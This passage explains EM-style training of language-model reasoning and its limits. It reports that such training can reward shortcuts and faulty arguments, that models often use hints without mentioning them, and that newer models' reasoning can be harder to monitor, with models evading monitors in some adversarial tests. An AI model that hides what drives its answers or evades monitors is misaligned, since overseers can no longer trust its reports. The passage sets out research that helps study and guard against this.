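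ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues published in 2023, does this in batches. The model writes many solutions to each problem, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest before repeating the process. Like the earlier update to the two-action policy, this multiplies the probability of each text by how often that text leads to success.

Discarding failures means that problems the model rarely solves contribute few texts or none. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan et al., 2023) introduced TRICE, a method that keeps one stored text for every question. The model writes the first text with a hint about the correct answer. At each training step, it writes a new text without the hint, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the correct answer. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025)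 classes TRICE as a form of EM that uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique for sampling from a distribution through a series of small random updates.

This rule produces the right distribution in the long run. If a text either leads to the correct answer or does not, the posterior is the model's own distribution restricted to texts that do, and every accepted text is a draw from it. The method is less accurate when acceptances are rare. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a stored text lasts for about 100 attempts, and the model keeps learning from it after it is outdated. That text may be the original one, written by a model that already had a hint about the answer.

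### Right answers with the wrong reasons

None of these methods checks the reasoning itself. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by a sound argument 20% of the time, reaches it by a faulty argument whose errors cancel 20% of the time, and reaches a wrong answer 60% of the time. One round of EM changes these figures to 50%, 50% and 0%. Further rounds change nothing, because the sound and faulty arguments get the same reward.

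Training can favour worse reasons. Suppose careful reasoning gives the wrong answer to 10% of the training questions, while a shortcut based on their wording is always right but would fail if they were worded differently. Each round of training then multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by 1/0.9, so if the two start out equally common, the shortcut is about eight times as common after 20 rounds.

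A sound argument may also have played no part in producing the answer. By the rules of probability, the same joint distribution of texts and answers can be written in two ways:

P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) = P(y | x) × P(z | x, y).

The left-hand side describes a model that reasons first and bases its answer on that reasoning, while the right-hand side describes one that chooses an answer first and then writes a text to go with it. Both can produce the same texts and answers equally often, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of transcripts, just as we could not tell from behaviour alone what a controller's memory does.

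A researcher can distinguish them by changing a step in the text, letting the model continue and checking whether the answer changes. If it does not, the original step was probably not needed, although the model may instead have corrected for the change. A researcher can also add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model answers B only when the hint is present, the hint caused the answer, and a complete account of the model's reasons would mention it.

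Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used hints in this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39%. Rewarding correct answers during training raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. One would expect this if the reward depends on the answer and only indirectly on the text. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

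The hints were also simple enough that the models could use them without writing anything down. Written reasoning is more likely to affect the answer when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, because the model then has to read its own earlier work. Even then, the text might record the calculation but not why the model chose that approach.

A text can be useful for monitoring without being a complete explanation, if it contains enough for a reader to recognise bad behaviour. Developers call this property monitorability, and it can decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", as The Stack noted. At most output lengths, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.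 OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to. An auditor who had found GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning to be a useful guide to its behaviour would have to repeat the tests on Astra before relying on Astra's reasoning in the same way.
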